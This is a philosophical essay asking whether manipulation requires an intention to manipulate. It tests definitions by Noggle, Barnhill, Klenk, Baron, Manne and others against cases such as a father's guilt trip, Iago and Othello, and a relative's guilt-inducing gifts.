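# Does manipulation require an intention to manipulate?

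## What would it mean for manipulation to require an intention?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people do, think or feel. Familiar examples are guilt trips, nagging, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle calls this ordinary manipulation, to distinguish it from the imagined cases in debates about free will, where a supernatural being or a brain engineer reprograms most of somebody's mind. Philosophers disagree about how to define ordinary manipulation, including whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate and, if so, what exactly the manipulator must intend.

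In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a guilt trip. Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, Mike, thinks she should save her money. Instead of talking about money, he tells her repeatedly over a weekend together that Brazil is dangerous and that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels very guilty and cancels the trip. Barnhill adds that Mike himself considers the guilt excessive. We can also suppose that he planned all this in the car on the way to see her.

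In another version of the case, Mike has no plan. He hears about the trip on Friday evening, is upset, and wants Janice at home. All weekend he says the same things in the same tone, never asking himself whether it would be fair for her to feel guilty. He would be offended if anyone called it a tactic. Janice feels just as guilty and still cancels her ticket.

Barnhill counts the guilt trip as manipulation, and few people would disagree when Mike planned it. The unplanned weekend is harder to classify. It differs from the planned one only in what went on in Mike's mind. Janice heard the same words and gave up the same holiday both times. The influence also worked equally well both times, which matters because Barnhill treats "manipulate" as a success term, a verb that applies only when the attempt succeeds.

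### Between persuasion and coercion

Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion, which are other ways of influencing behaviour. To persuade Janice, Mike could have shown her what the trip would cost and what she would have left afterwards, and let her judge for herself how much that mattered. To coerce her, he could have threatened to put her out of the house.

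In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk points out that coercion also works through reasons. A credible threat gives the target a good reason to comply, and a threat that doesn't give one fails. If Janice faced eviction, she would understand her situation perfectly well, but her father would have made it worse. The guilt trip fits neither description, because Mike keeps his real objection to himself and imposes no penalty so heavy that Janice could not reasonably be expected to resist it.

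Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent places manipulation between persuasion and coercion. One of its examples is a patient who takes a drug without being convinced that he needs it, because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. But many other influences also fall between persuasion and coercion. People dress up for job interviews. Health campaigns show smokers graphic pictures of the dangers, even when the smokers learn nothing new from them. Someone asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious manner. None of these is an argument or a threat, yet it would be odd to call all of them manipulative. A definition has to distinguish manipulation from the other influences in this middle region, and an intention requirement is one proposal for doing so.

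### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

When we say that Mike manipulated his daughter, we are usually criticising him. This makes it easy to confuse two questions that Noggle separates in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: which forms of influence are manipulative (the identification question), and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, likewise separates the meaning of the word "manipulation" from the moral status of manipulation. Noggle had already drawn the distinction in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), where he asked what could unite cases as different as lying, tempting and conditioning, and, separately, what makes manipulation wrong when it involves no deception.

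Whether an act is manipulative and whether it is wrong are separate questions. For example, an interrogator might flatter a captured terrorist until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb. One can call this manipulation and still think that he did the right thing. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, warn against inferring "immoral" from "manipulative". The philosopher Allen Wood goes further and argues that "manipulation", unlike "murder", should not be defined as wrongful. He thinks moral argument goes better when a word like "manipulation" picks out facts about a situation, which people can then give as reasons for condemning or approving what happened.

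The separation is useful here because intentions affect blame. A father who planned the weekend seems worse than one who blundered through it, but both may have manipulated Janice, one more culpably than the other. The difference in blame does not show that only the planner manipulated her. Someone can break a vase by accident, but a false statement made in good faith is a mistake rather than a lie. The dispute about intention is partly about whether manipulation can be accidental, like breaking something, or must be intentional, like lying.

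### Four things an intention requirement could demand

The claim that manipulation requires an intention can mean at least four things:

- An aim to influence: the manipulator wants the target to do, think or feel something.
- An intention to lead astray: the manipulator wants this to happen through worse reasoning, or through beliefs, emotions or desires that are worse than they should be.
- An aim to manipulate as such: the manipulator thinks of the act as manipulation and aims at it under that description.
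- Conscious awareness: the manipulator knows, at the time, of having whichever of these aims the definition requires.

Klenk raises several of these points as questions about Noggle's 1996 definition. Must the manipulator aim at a faulty state of mind, or only at a particular state of mind, which may happen to be faulty? Must he have in mind the standard that the target will violate? Can he pursue an aim without being conscious of it at the time?

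The guilt trip shows how much the demands differ. On the unplanned weekend, Mike certainly aims to influence Janice. He wants her to stay, and he may well want her to feel guilty. But he does not want her to feel guiltier than she should, though she may in fact feel far guiltier than that. If pressed on Sunday night, he might say that a daughter who frightens her mother ought to feel bad about it.

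On the planned weekend, he does want her to feel guiltier than a holiday warrants. He knows the guilt is excessive and counts on it, so he intends to lead her astray. But he sees himself as looking after her savings and may never think of this as manipulation. A definition that required an aim to manipulate as such would imply that he isn't manipulating her. It would also imply that a small child who has never acquired the concept of manipulation cannot manipulate anyone.

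Requiring awareness is different from requiring an aim, since someone can have any of the three aims with or without being aware of it. Suppose Mike decided years ago that his daughter responds only to manipulation, and used that very word to himself. The decision has since become a habit. It still shapes what he says this weekend, but he gives it no thought and would sincerely deny it. He then aims to manipulate without being aware of the aim. Some will doubt that his aim can still be an aim to manipulate, under that description, so long after he stopped thinking about it. It is easier to accept that Mike could want Janice to feel guilty without noticing that he wants it. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop draft on well-meant manipulation, says that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that intentional behaviour need not be "entirely deliberate or self-transparent".

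Two philosophers can therefore agree that manipulation requires an intention and still disagree about whether Mike meets that requirement in the case of the unplanned weekend. He does if an aim to influence is enough, but not if the intention must be to lead someone astray.

### Intending, foreseeing and being reckless

People also cause results that they expect but don't aim at. Criminal law distinguishes these cases. Under the definitions published by the Oregon Department of Justice (2025), a person acts intentionally when they have a conscious objective to cause a result. The UMKC School of Law's text of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines two weaker attitudes. A person causes a result knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow, and recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.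 Negligence is weaker still, because a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

LawShelf, a provider of online law courses, illustrates the difference between intending and knowing with the example of Wilma, who blows up an aeroplane to kill Fred and Betty. She intends their deaths, but she doesn't want the ninety-eight other people on board to die, though she knows that the explosion will kill them too.

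Mike can stand in any of these relations to his daughter's excessive guilt:

- He intends it if his plan depends on it, so that he would try something else if she felt only as much guilt as the trip deserved.
- He merely foresees it if he tells her once that her mother has been sleeping badly, because he thinks she ought to know, while being certain that she will take it too hard. He would tell her even if he expected her to take it calmly.
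- He is reckless if he suspects that she will take it too hard and carries on because he wants her at home.
- He is negligent if the possibility never crosses his mind, although any attentive father would have seen it.

These distinctions are difficult to apply because people intend their means as well as their ends. If Mike uses guilt to keep Janice at home, he intends the guilt. It is less clear that he intends the guilt to be excessive. A defender of a strong intention requirement can say that he does whenever only an excessive amount would have worked. Klenk, writing about manipulators in general, replies that they care about getting people to act in a certain way, and that the lapse in the target's thinking is a side effect. Each description can be true of some fathers. One way to tell which fits Mike is to ask what he would have done if he had believed the guilt was fair. If he would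 have said exactly the same things, his plan did not depend on the guilt being unfair.

### How cases test a definition

Philosophers test definitions of manipulation against cases. A definition is too narrow if it excludes clear cases of manipulation, and too broad if it includes things that clearly are not manipulation. Barnhill finds both faults in the literature. The political theorist Alan Ware defined manipulation as a kind of covert influence, which succeeds without the target's knowledge or understanding. This is too narrow because it leaves out Janice, who may see exactly what her father is doing but still feel guilty and cancel. Faden and Beauchamp defined psychological manipulation as influence through mental processes other than those involved in understanding. This is too broad because flirting works through such processes, and asking for a date flirtatiously need not be manipulative.

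Pairs of cases that differ in few respects are especially useful. Barnhill compares her guilt trip with a "guilt talk". Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father, Mike, again spends two days working on her guilt, this time by telling her that the theft was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it, but he has not manipulated her. Making someone feel guilty is therefore not enough for manipulation. Barnhill's explanation is that Mike considers the guilt about the theft appropriate and the guilt about the holiday excessive. She draws a similar contrast with the smell of baking. In her view, sellers who bake cookies before showing their house to buyers are manipulating them, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating passers-by. Her reason is that a good smell is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie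 but a poor one for buying a house.

The planned and unplanned weekends are another such pair, differing in Mike's state of mind. If the unplanned weekend is manipulation, any definition that requires an intention to lead astray is too narrow.

The opposite view also faces awkward cases. Suppose that Janice's mother, alone in the kitchen, tells a friend on the telephone how frightened she is. Janice overhears, feels the same excessive guilt and cancels her trip. Her mother has influenced her for the worse, but it would be strange to call this manipulation. A definition based only on the effect on Janice would be too broad. In Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk sets aside merely accidental influence from the outset, but holds that influence can be non-accidental without anyone intending it.

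The counterexample works only if Mike did manipulate somebody on the unplanned weekend. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires an intention to lead astray can deny that he did and call him overbearing instead. Surveying the public might not settle the matter. In their overview chapter *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk question how far laypeople's intuitions can support conclusions about the nature of manipulation, especially if the concept turns out to be a technical one. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman drew a more drastic conclusion from such counterexamples. She suggested in 1995 that many features bear on whether an influence is manipulative, including deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, but that no single one is necessary or sufficient.

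Most philosophers in the debate are still looking for a definition of manipulation, and their proposals treat intention in three ways. Intentionalist accounts, such as Noggle's of 1996, require an intention to lead the target astray. Less demanding accounts require only that the manipulator aims to influence the target, perhaps unconsciously, and cares too little about the target's reasons. On Klenk's view, for example, manipulators choose a method because it is effective and not because it helps the target to see reasons. Influence-centred accounts define manipulation by how the influence works on the target, regardless of the manipulator's state of mind.

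## Why do many philosophers require an intention to lead the target astray?

Noggle gave the best-known intentionalist definition in *Manipulative Actions*. To act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Noggle compares these states to levers with ideal settings, and a manipulator tries to push a lever away from its ideal setting. Few people have ideal beliefs or emotions to begin with, so Noggle adds in a note that, strictly, the manipulator tries to leave the target further from the ideal than before.

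### Standards for belief, desire and emotion

Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant. The requirement of relevance explains how someone can manipulate without saying anything false. A charity may collect for a good cause without mentioning that a very large share of the money goes on overheads, including high salaries. A manipulator can also give a listener so many true but irrelevant facts that she can no longer concentrate on the relevant ones.

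A person's desires should match what she herself believes she has most reason to do. Temptation can make her want something else more. Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Satan could succeed by making Christ want the bread more than he wants to do what he thinks best, even if Christ still believes he should fast. Conditioning can have a similar effect. Students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and he was soon lecturing from the hallway. If so, he had acquired a desire to move without believing he had a reason to.

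Emotions are more complicated because each has its own conditions. An emotion should rest on true beliefs and fit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some sadness would be fitting, but Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make Peter angry with her. Emotions should also draw our attention to things in proportion to their importance, and Noggle uses this condition to explain sulking. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows which food he prefers, so his sulking tells her nothing new. He is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should on her night to choose.

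### Iago and Othello

Shakespeare's Iago manipulates both Othello's beliefs and his emotions. He wants Othello to believe that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful with Cassio, so he drops hints until Othello is suspicious. When a misplaced handkerchief turns up in Cassio's possession, Othello sees it as evidence, though he would normally have thought nothing of it. Iago knows it proves nothing. He also plays on Othello's jealousy and anger, which would be fitting only if the suspicion were true, and Othello murders Desdemona.

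Suppose an honest officer had found the handkerchief, drawn the wrong conclusion and warned Othello in the same words as Iago. Othello would have made the same mistake, but on Noggle's definition the officer would not have acted manipulatively, because he was trying to tell Othello the truth. Suppose instead that Desdemona really had been unfaithful and Iago didn't know it. Iago would still have acted manipulatively, because he was trying to make Othello believe something he thought was false.

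By Noggle's definition, Iago would have acted manipulatively even if Othello had ignored him. Noggle is defining acting manipulatively, which a person can do without succeeding, so his definition is compatible with Barnhill's view that "manipulate" is a success term.

### Whose standards count?

People often disagree about how much fear or guilt a situation warrants, so Noggle has to specify whose view counts. He doubts that there are objective standards for every emotion, or a formula for deciding which facts are relevant. Using the target's own standards would also be a problem, because a manipulator may not know them. Noggle settles on what the manipulator thinks would be ideal for the target.

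By this standard, Mike acts manipulatively on the planned weekend but not on the unplanned one, because on the unplanned one he thinks the guilt is fair, even if it is really excessive.

### What other definitions require

Several other philosophers include an intention in their definitions of manipulation, but they disagree about what the manipulator must intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes most of the main versions.

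Claudia Mills's 1995 definition is close to Noggle's. Her manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle objects that many manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, gives the example of someone who keeps smoking in front of a person who has quit, and leaves cigarettes where that person will find them. This is manipulative, but the smoker gives no argument for smoking. Gorin also finds a tension in Mills's view. Mills thinks manipulators judge reasons by whether they work, but then a manipulator should be happy to use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one.

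Massimo Renzo requires at least as much intention as Noggle. In his 2025 definition, the manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, in order to make them fall short. The target can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, writing in 1992, instead require that the manipulator's main intention be to obtain agreement by putting calculated pressure on whatever seems manipulable in the other person's motivation, and no longer to convince that person in good faith. This takes planning, so Mike's unplanned weekend would not count as manipulation. But someone can apply such calculated pressure without thinking that it will make the target's emotions or reasoning worse than they should be.

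Jason Hanna's 2015 wording is weaker still. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, involves the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation for the worse. Read literally, this requires the manipulator to use the means intentionally, but not to intend the damage they do. Mike could then manipulate Janice on the unplanned weekend if he meant to work on her guilt and the guilt made her think less well, even if he did not believe it was excessive.

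In 2018, Gorin published a definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". This could mean that the manipulator wants the influence to miss the target's reasons, or only that he deliberately chooses a method without being guided by them. The working draft favours the second, weaker reading. Gorin points out there that someone arguing honestly will usually stop on noticing that the argument is unsound, even if the listener accepts it. Most manipulators would carry on because they care only about whether the method works, not because they want the listener to reason badly.

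Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and could not easily become aware of. As the encyclopedia quotes it, their definition doesn't explicitly require the manipulator to intend anything. People usually hide things on purpose, but an influence can also escape notice when nobody has tried to conceal it, so being hidden and being intended are separate conditions. Gregory Whitfield also emphasises concealment, but he explicitly includes intention, defining manipulation as an intentional attempt to influence someone by methods that make the manipulator's own intentions deniable.

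Of these definitions, only those of Noggle, Mills and Renzo clearly require an intention to lead the target astray. The others support the more general claim that manipulation is intentional.

### The arguments for the requirement

Noggle's main argument compares manipulation with lying, which is one way of manipulating people and depends on what the speaker believes. He argues that if manipulation did not depend on the manipulator's beliefs, someone could manipulate you merely by telling you something she believed to be true and relevant. For the sake of symmetry, he holds that manipulating someone's desires or emotions also depends on the manipulator's beliefs.

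The argument depends heavily on comparing manipulation to lying rather than to misleading. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions in good faith has misled him without lying. If manipulating is more like misleading, the comparison supports the view that manipulation does not require an intention to lead the target astray. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, a critique of definitions that rely on the influencer's own standards, notes that Hanna would give up the comparison with lying altogether. The appeal to symmetry is also weak, since it gives no independent reason to think that guilt trips work like lies.

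Noggle's better argument is that the same method can be manipulative in one setting and harmless in another. A friend describes starving children in vivid detail so that you will give their suffering the weight it deserves. A therapist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. The friend is working on your emotions, as Iago works on Othello's, and the therapist is using the technique of Skinner's students, yet neither seems to be manipulating anyone. Noggle concludes that no list of methods could define manipulation, and that it depends instead on the direction in which the influencer means to move the target.

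These examples show that direction matters, but they don't show whether it is the intended or the actual direction, because the friend and the therapist both move people the way they mean to. Someone who rejects the intention requirement can say that the friend is not manipulative because the sympathy really is appropriate. To decide between the two explanations, we need cases in which the influencer is wrong about the direction.

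Accidents support the requirement less than one might expect. The requirement does exclude Janice's mother, whose telephone call Janice overheard. But a much weaker condition, an aim to influence, would also exclude accidents of this kind, since the mother was not trying to influence Janice at all. An intention to lead astray is needed only to exclude honest mistakes, like the officer's about the handkerchief.

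Noggle also argues on practical grounds that it makes little sense to forbid people to act manipulatively if they can't tell when they are doing it. On his definition, they can tell just by examining their own intentions, but other people usually can't tell. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle accepts this, and recommends relying on people's consciences more than on blame or punishment.

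Werner doubts that the definition offers much help even to conscientious people. They are supposed to follow their own ideals but also consider what would be ideal for someone else, who may have different needs and values, and it isn't clear how they should combine the two. If they only ask what they would want in the other person's place, they may ignore what makes that person different, but if they adopt all of that person's values, they are no longer using their own standards.

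Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because it is a special way of using someone as a means, which Kant's moral philosophy forbids. On his view, manipulators make use of the target's ability to respond to reasons rather than disabling it. Iago needs Othello to weigh evidence and draw conclusions, and arranges things so that Othello's reasoning serves Iago's ends. Renzo thinks this objection also applies to well-meant manipulation, because the manipulator still imposes an end on the target, even if that end is the target's own success.

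Nobody can turn another person's agency to their own ends in this way by accident, so Renzo's argument gives a good reason to treat intended manipulation as a distinctive wrong. But it probably doesn't show that all manipulation is intended. Someone could agree with everything Renzo says about Iago and still hold that Mike manipulated Janice on the unplanned weekend, and wronged her less or in a different way. Renzo explains when and why manipulation is wrong, but would need a further step to reach a definition of it.

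### The sincere zealot

Noggle discusses a case in which the influencer is mistaken about what would lead people astray. A racist tries to make others afraid of members of another race, and sincerely thinks that they ought to be afraid. Noggle thinks the racist does not act manipulatively, though a cynic who gave the same speech without believing it would. Noggle is not defending the sincere racist, who may even be worse than the cynic because he really holds the pernicious beliefs. But he holds that racism and manipulation are different vices, and that calling the sincere racist manipulative is like calling someone a liar for sincerely preaching that the earth is flat.

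He says the same about children who sulk because they think they are entitled to more attention than they are, and about advertisers who believe their own advertisements. He acknowledges that some people find this counterintuitive. The philosopher Gillian Brock had suggested the sincere advertiser to him as a counterexample.

Werner strengthens the objection with the example of Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever best serves him. He lies, flatters and plays on people's fears whenever it helps him. But he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so on this account he cannot act manipulatively while pursuing his own interests. The more self-centred someone is, the harder it is to call him a manipulator, when one would expect the reverse. Egon is an extreme case, but most people are a little like him. A father who easily believes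 that his daughter owes him her company is less likely to count as manipulating her than one who doubts it.

A defender might reply that Egon has no real view about what is ideal for other people, only about what is convenient for himself. This is plausible, but to distinguish genuine views about someone's good from disguised self-interest, we have to ask whether those views are at all reasonable, and Noggle wanted a definition that avoids that question.

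Werner also argues that Noggle's definition is too broad. He imagines a racist school principal who thinks it best for a particular student to remain uneducated. One day, out of professional habit, the principal treats her with respect and gives her useful information. He believes that he is leading her away from her ideal condition, so the definition seems to count him as manipulating her. This objection is less convincing, because Noggle's definition requires an attempt to move the target in what the manipulator considers the wrong direction. The principal foresees that result but doesn't intend it.

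Hanna instead asks whether the target's new state of mind is in fact faulty. By this standard, the zealot manipulates his audience if their fear is unwarranted. But Werner points out that two people might think carefully about what one of them ought to feel, agree, and both be wrong. If one then helps the other to feel that way, it would be strange to call this manipulation. There may also be no objectively correct amount of guilt or fear in many everyday situations. Noggle later proposed using both standards. He would use the influencer's own standard to judge whether an individual acted manipulatively, and an objective one for public policy, such as whether to encourage doctors to steer patients' choices. Werner objects that this leaves two unconnected concepts of manipulation.

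Changing the standard does not by itself remove the intention requirement. The zealot intends to cause fear, and we can assume the fear is unwarranted. He manipulates his audience if that is enough for manipulation, but not if he must also intend the fear to be unwarranted, whatever standard we use to assess it. The disagreement over the zealot is therefore about both who sets the standard and whether a manipulator must aim to violate it.

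Some people, unlike the zealot and the cynic, don't much care whether what they say is true. In the doctoral thesis *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) defends and develops Noggle's definition and argues for extending it to "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk without regard for the truth. One of Dunstan's examples of apparently manipulative influence is a television preacher who has been predicting the end of the world for ten years while selling emergency rations. If she has never asked herself whether the prophecy is true, she is not trying to make her viewers believe something she thinks false, so Noggle's original definition would not apply to her. The extended definition would, but it requires accepting that a manipulator can lack the intention to lead anyone astray.

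### Klenk's counterexamples

The zealot is a problem for Noggle because the zealot's audience ends up with a faulty emotion that he did not intend to be faulty. Klenk looks for cases in which the manipulator isn't aiming at a faulty state of mind and the target may not end up in one.

In his case of emotional blackmail, Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Noggle could try to treat this like Hansel's sulking and say that Mark wants his feelings to weigh more with Carola than they should. But if the threat is credible, Carola is right to give it a great deal of weight. Her fear is appropriate, her beliefs are true, and eating a bad lunch may well be the sensible choice. It is hard to find any standard that Mark wants her to violate. An intentionalist's best reply may be that this is coercion, not manipulation. That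 reply is tempting for a threat as serious as Mark's, but less so for milder emotional blackmail, such as threatening to end a friendship.

Klenk's example of peer pressure is less clear. Taylor needs a cheap room in an expensive city and ends up in a fraternity house where everyone drinks heavily. He hates drinking but feels that he must join in to keep his place. In Klenk's story, none of the housemates does anything to make him drink, so someone could reasonably deny that Taylor has a manipulator. To test Noggle's definition, we have to add one, such as a housemate who keeps handing Taylor beers and asking in front of the others whether he really fits in. This housemate wants Taylor to drink but need not want him to misjudge anything, because people who don't drink may really be unpopular there.

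In another of Klenk's examples, the manager of a school cafeteria knows that the position of food affects what students choose, and puts the healthy dishes where they will sell best. Klenk thinks this is arguably manipulation. The manager wants the students to eat better. If they choose salad for a poor reason, such as its position, he accepts that as a side effect but doesn't aim at it. Klenk adds that a manager who did aim at it would seem neither more nor less manipulative than one who only wanted the students to eat more salad.

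Under Noggle's 1996 definition, the manager may not be manipulating anyone. If he thinks that health deserves more attention than students normally give it, he may see himself as moving them towards the ideal, like the friend who describes the starving children. Whether this verdict is right depends on intuitions that philosophers do not share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus about which of these subtle influences on choice, known as nudges, are manipulative. The case is therefore a weak argument against someone who was not already inclined to call the manager a manipulator.

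In the last of the four cases, a politician notices that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, although she doesn't care about it at all. It is reasonable to accept a good argument for a true conclusion, so she doesn't seem to be leading the voters astray. Klenk anticipates the reply that the voters do violate a standard, which is that one should not act on insincere influence. He rejects this reply as close to circular, because it would make manipulation an attempt to get people to violate a rule against being manipulated.

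A simpler reply is that if the politician wants voters to think she cares about the environment, she is trying to give them a false belief about herself, and we need no special rule to explain what is wrong with that. Gorin describes the same kind of deception in an example of flattery. Carlos tells his boss that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. He does think so, but he would have said it anyway, because he is only trying to win her favour. He needs this true compliment to give her a false impression of his motives.

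This reply covers the politician only if she is counting on the voters' mistake about her. If she will keep her promises and the voters care only about policy, she deceives nobody about anything that matters to them. But then it is also much less obvious that she is manipulating anyone, since she is giving people good arguments for something she will actually do.

Gorin gives a harder case, in which James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, is persuaded and kills himself. James has not interfered with his cousin's reasoning, and the arguments may be as good as any there are. If James thinks that suicide is a bad response to losing one's faith, an intentionalist can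 say that James is exploiting a mistake Jacques had already made. But if James agrees with Jacques, the intentionalist can't say this, because James wants Jacques to follow what they both regard as good reasons. James still chooses those reasons only because they will lead Jacques to kill himself.

Klenk concludes that philosophers should look at what manipulators fail to care about instead of what they intend. But his four cases are not equally strong. It is disputed whether the cafeteria manager manipulates anyone, and the politician is a problem for the requirement only when she is least clearly a manipulator. Emotional blackmail and peer pressure are stronger cases, because few people would deny that they can be manipulative.

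### Pressure as weakness of will

One response is that manipulation comes in two kinds, trickery and pressure. Joel Rudinow proposed such a definition in 1978, on which a manipulator either deceives a person or plays on their supposed weakness. This fits the examples well, but it doesn't explain what such different tactics have in common that makes them both manipulation, as a definition was supposed to do.

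Noggle defends a more recent answer, the Mistake Account, in a 2025 book. As he summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or excessive guilt. Pressure works when, and because, the target acts from weakness of will (akrasia), which means doing one thing while believing that there is more reason to do another. Noggle had already used this idea to explain temptation in the 1996 paper, and he now applies it to nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

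This is convincing in some cases. A parent may buy a teenager a new phone to end three weeks of nagging, while still believing that the teenager should not have one. Taylor may judge that he ought to refuse the next beer but take it anyway because everyone is looking at him. Both have made a mistake by their own standards, although nobody has deceived them.

But people who give in to pressure are not always weak-willed. If Taylor really can't afford to live anywhere else, he may decide that keeping the room is worth having to drink. Carola may think it obviously better to eat a bad lunch than to let Mark hurt himself. Their choices are unpleasant but not mistaken, so the Mistake Account implies that they have not been manipulated. Noggle could answer that such pressure is closer to coercion, or to a hard bargain, but his account would then depend on a controversial claim about which cases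 of pressure are manipulative. His encyclopedia entry cites doubts raised by Cohen and leaves open whether the explanation in terms of akrasia will prove convincing.

It is also uncertain whether the Mistake Account still requires an intention. According to Werner, Noggle's 2020 version treats manipulation as essentially an attempt to get people to make some kind of mistake. Noggle presented that version as an extension of his earlier view, not a revision, which suggests that he kept the intention. But in his summary of the 2025 book, he mentions only influence that operates by inducing a mistake. In the same encyclopedia entry, which he revised in 2026, he credits Marcia Baron and Kate Manne with "compelling reasons" for thinking that an intention to lead astray is too much to require. This does not settle whether the book keeps the requirement, but it suggests that Noggle, the philosopher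 most closely associated with the requirement, is no longer confident that a definition needs it.

If inducing a mistake is enough for manipulation, then Mike manipulated Janice on both weekends, assuming that her excessive guilt counts as a mistake. But her mother's telephone call led Janice into the same mistake. Without some further condition, the Mistake Account would imply that her mother manipulated her too, even though her mother did not know that Janice was listening.

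## Can people manipulate without knowing that they do?

In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), the philosopher Marcia Baron proposes a condition that would exclude the mother's telephone call but requires much less than Noggle's 1996 definition. "Mens rea", Latin for "guilty mind", is the legal term for the mental element of an offence. Baron thinks the mental element of manipulation can be just "a combination of intent and recklessness" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator wants to get someone to do something and is reckless about the means. She need not want the other person to think or feel anything unreasonable, and she need not even be aware of her own aim.

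### An aim and too little concern

Mike has an aim of this kind on both weekends, because he wants Janice to cancel her holiday. On the planned weekend he also intends her to feel excessive guilt, but on Baron's view it is enough that he wants her at home and cares too little about how he keeps her there.

"Recklessness" is not quite the right word for this, because in the Model Penal Code it implies awareness of a risk. On the unplanned weekend Mike is therefore negligent at most, and a strictly legal reading of Baron's formula would clear him. That reading would also fit badly with the rest of her view, since people who haven't noticed that they are trying to get their way will seldom have thought about the risks of their methods. The proposal makes better sense if it covers people who have too little concern for how they influence others, whether or not they have noticed a risk.

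Even then, it describes only a state of mind. A father who locked his daughter in her room until her flight had left would also want his way and care too little about how he got it, but he would be using force, not manipulation. The encyclopedia makes a similar objection to a 2003 paper in which Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense. In Baron's account, manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, while people with the opposite vice do too little, for example by letting a drunken guest drive home. But people also go too far when they coerce someone or keep repeating good arguments to a person who has asked not to hear them, and neither is manipulation. The comparison with vices is still useful because people are often unaware of their vices. Vain people rarely think they are vain, and people who are always managing others may not notice that they do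 it.

Baron also denies that manipulators must intend their action under the description "manipulation." People usually intend an action under some descriptions and not others. Someone clearing out an attic may intend to throw away an ugly painting without intending to throw away a masterpiece, even if the painting is one. Similarly, Mike may intend to guilt-trip someone without intending to manipulate them. If manipulators had to think of what they do as manipulation, people could avoid being manipulative by never asking themselves whether they were.

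Kate Manne gives a gentler example in her workshop paper *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*. The heroine of the film *Amélie* secretly sets out to make people happy. She engineers a love affair and convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. Amélie plans all this carefully, so she knows what she wants people to do and feel, but she presumably thinks of it as helping them. Manne still considers her a master manipulator, because she arranges other people's lives as if she were directing a film. Manne also observes that most of us, when accused of being manipulative, swear that we are not that kind of person, and that this is often self-deception. If manipulation required an aim to manipulate as such, a sincere denial would be excellent evidence of innocence.

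### Joan's presents

Amélie knows what effect she is after, but Manne's 2014 chapter, *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive*, discusses people who may not. Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention, and the presents make them feel guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manne tells the story so that it seems plausible both that Joan's giving is a manipulative attempt to make her relatives feel guilty and that she doesn't consciously intend this. If both are true, someone can manipulate others without being aware of the aim that makes her behaviour manipulative.

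Suppose Joan's nephew hasn't called since the spring. For his birthday she sends him a watch that costs more than he earns in a month, with a card saying she hopes he isn't too busy to wear it. While choosing the watch, she thought only about how much he would like it. He feels terrible and drives over to see her that weekend. If a friend suggested that she had wanted him to feel terrible, Joan would be hurt and would sincerely deny it.

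Joan's case counts most directly against requiring conscious awareness, one of the four things that an intention requirement could demand. It also counts against requiring an aim to manipulate as such, unless Joan unconsciously thinks of her presents as manipulation. Nothing in the story suggests that she does.

The case is less decisive about an intention to lead astray. Joan believes her relatives neglect her, so she may also believe, at some level, that they ought to feel guilty. On Noggle's 1996 definition, which relies on the manipulator's own standards, she would then not be acting manipulatively even if she were trying to make them feel guilty. But she could believe that her nephew should feel guilty about not calling and still admit, if she thought about it, that he shouldn't feel guilty about a watch he never asked for. In that case an intentionalist could say that she unconsciously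 wants him to feel guilt she would consider misplaced. Whether Joan is a counterexample to Noggle depends on which of these is true of her.

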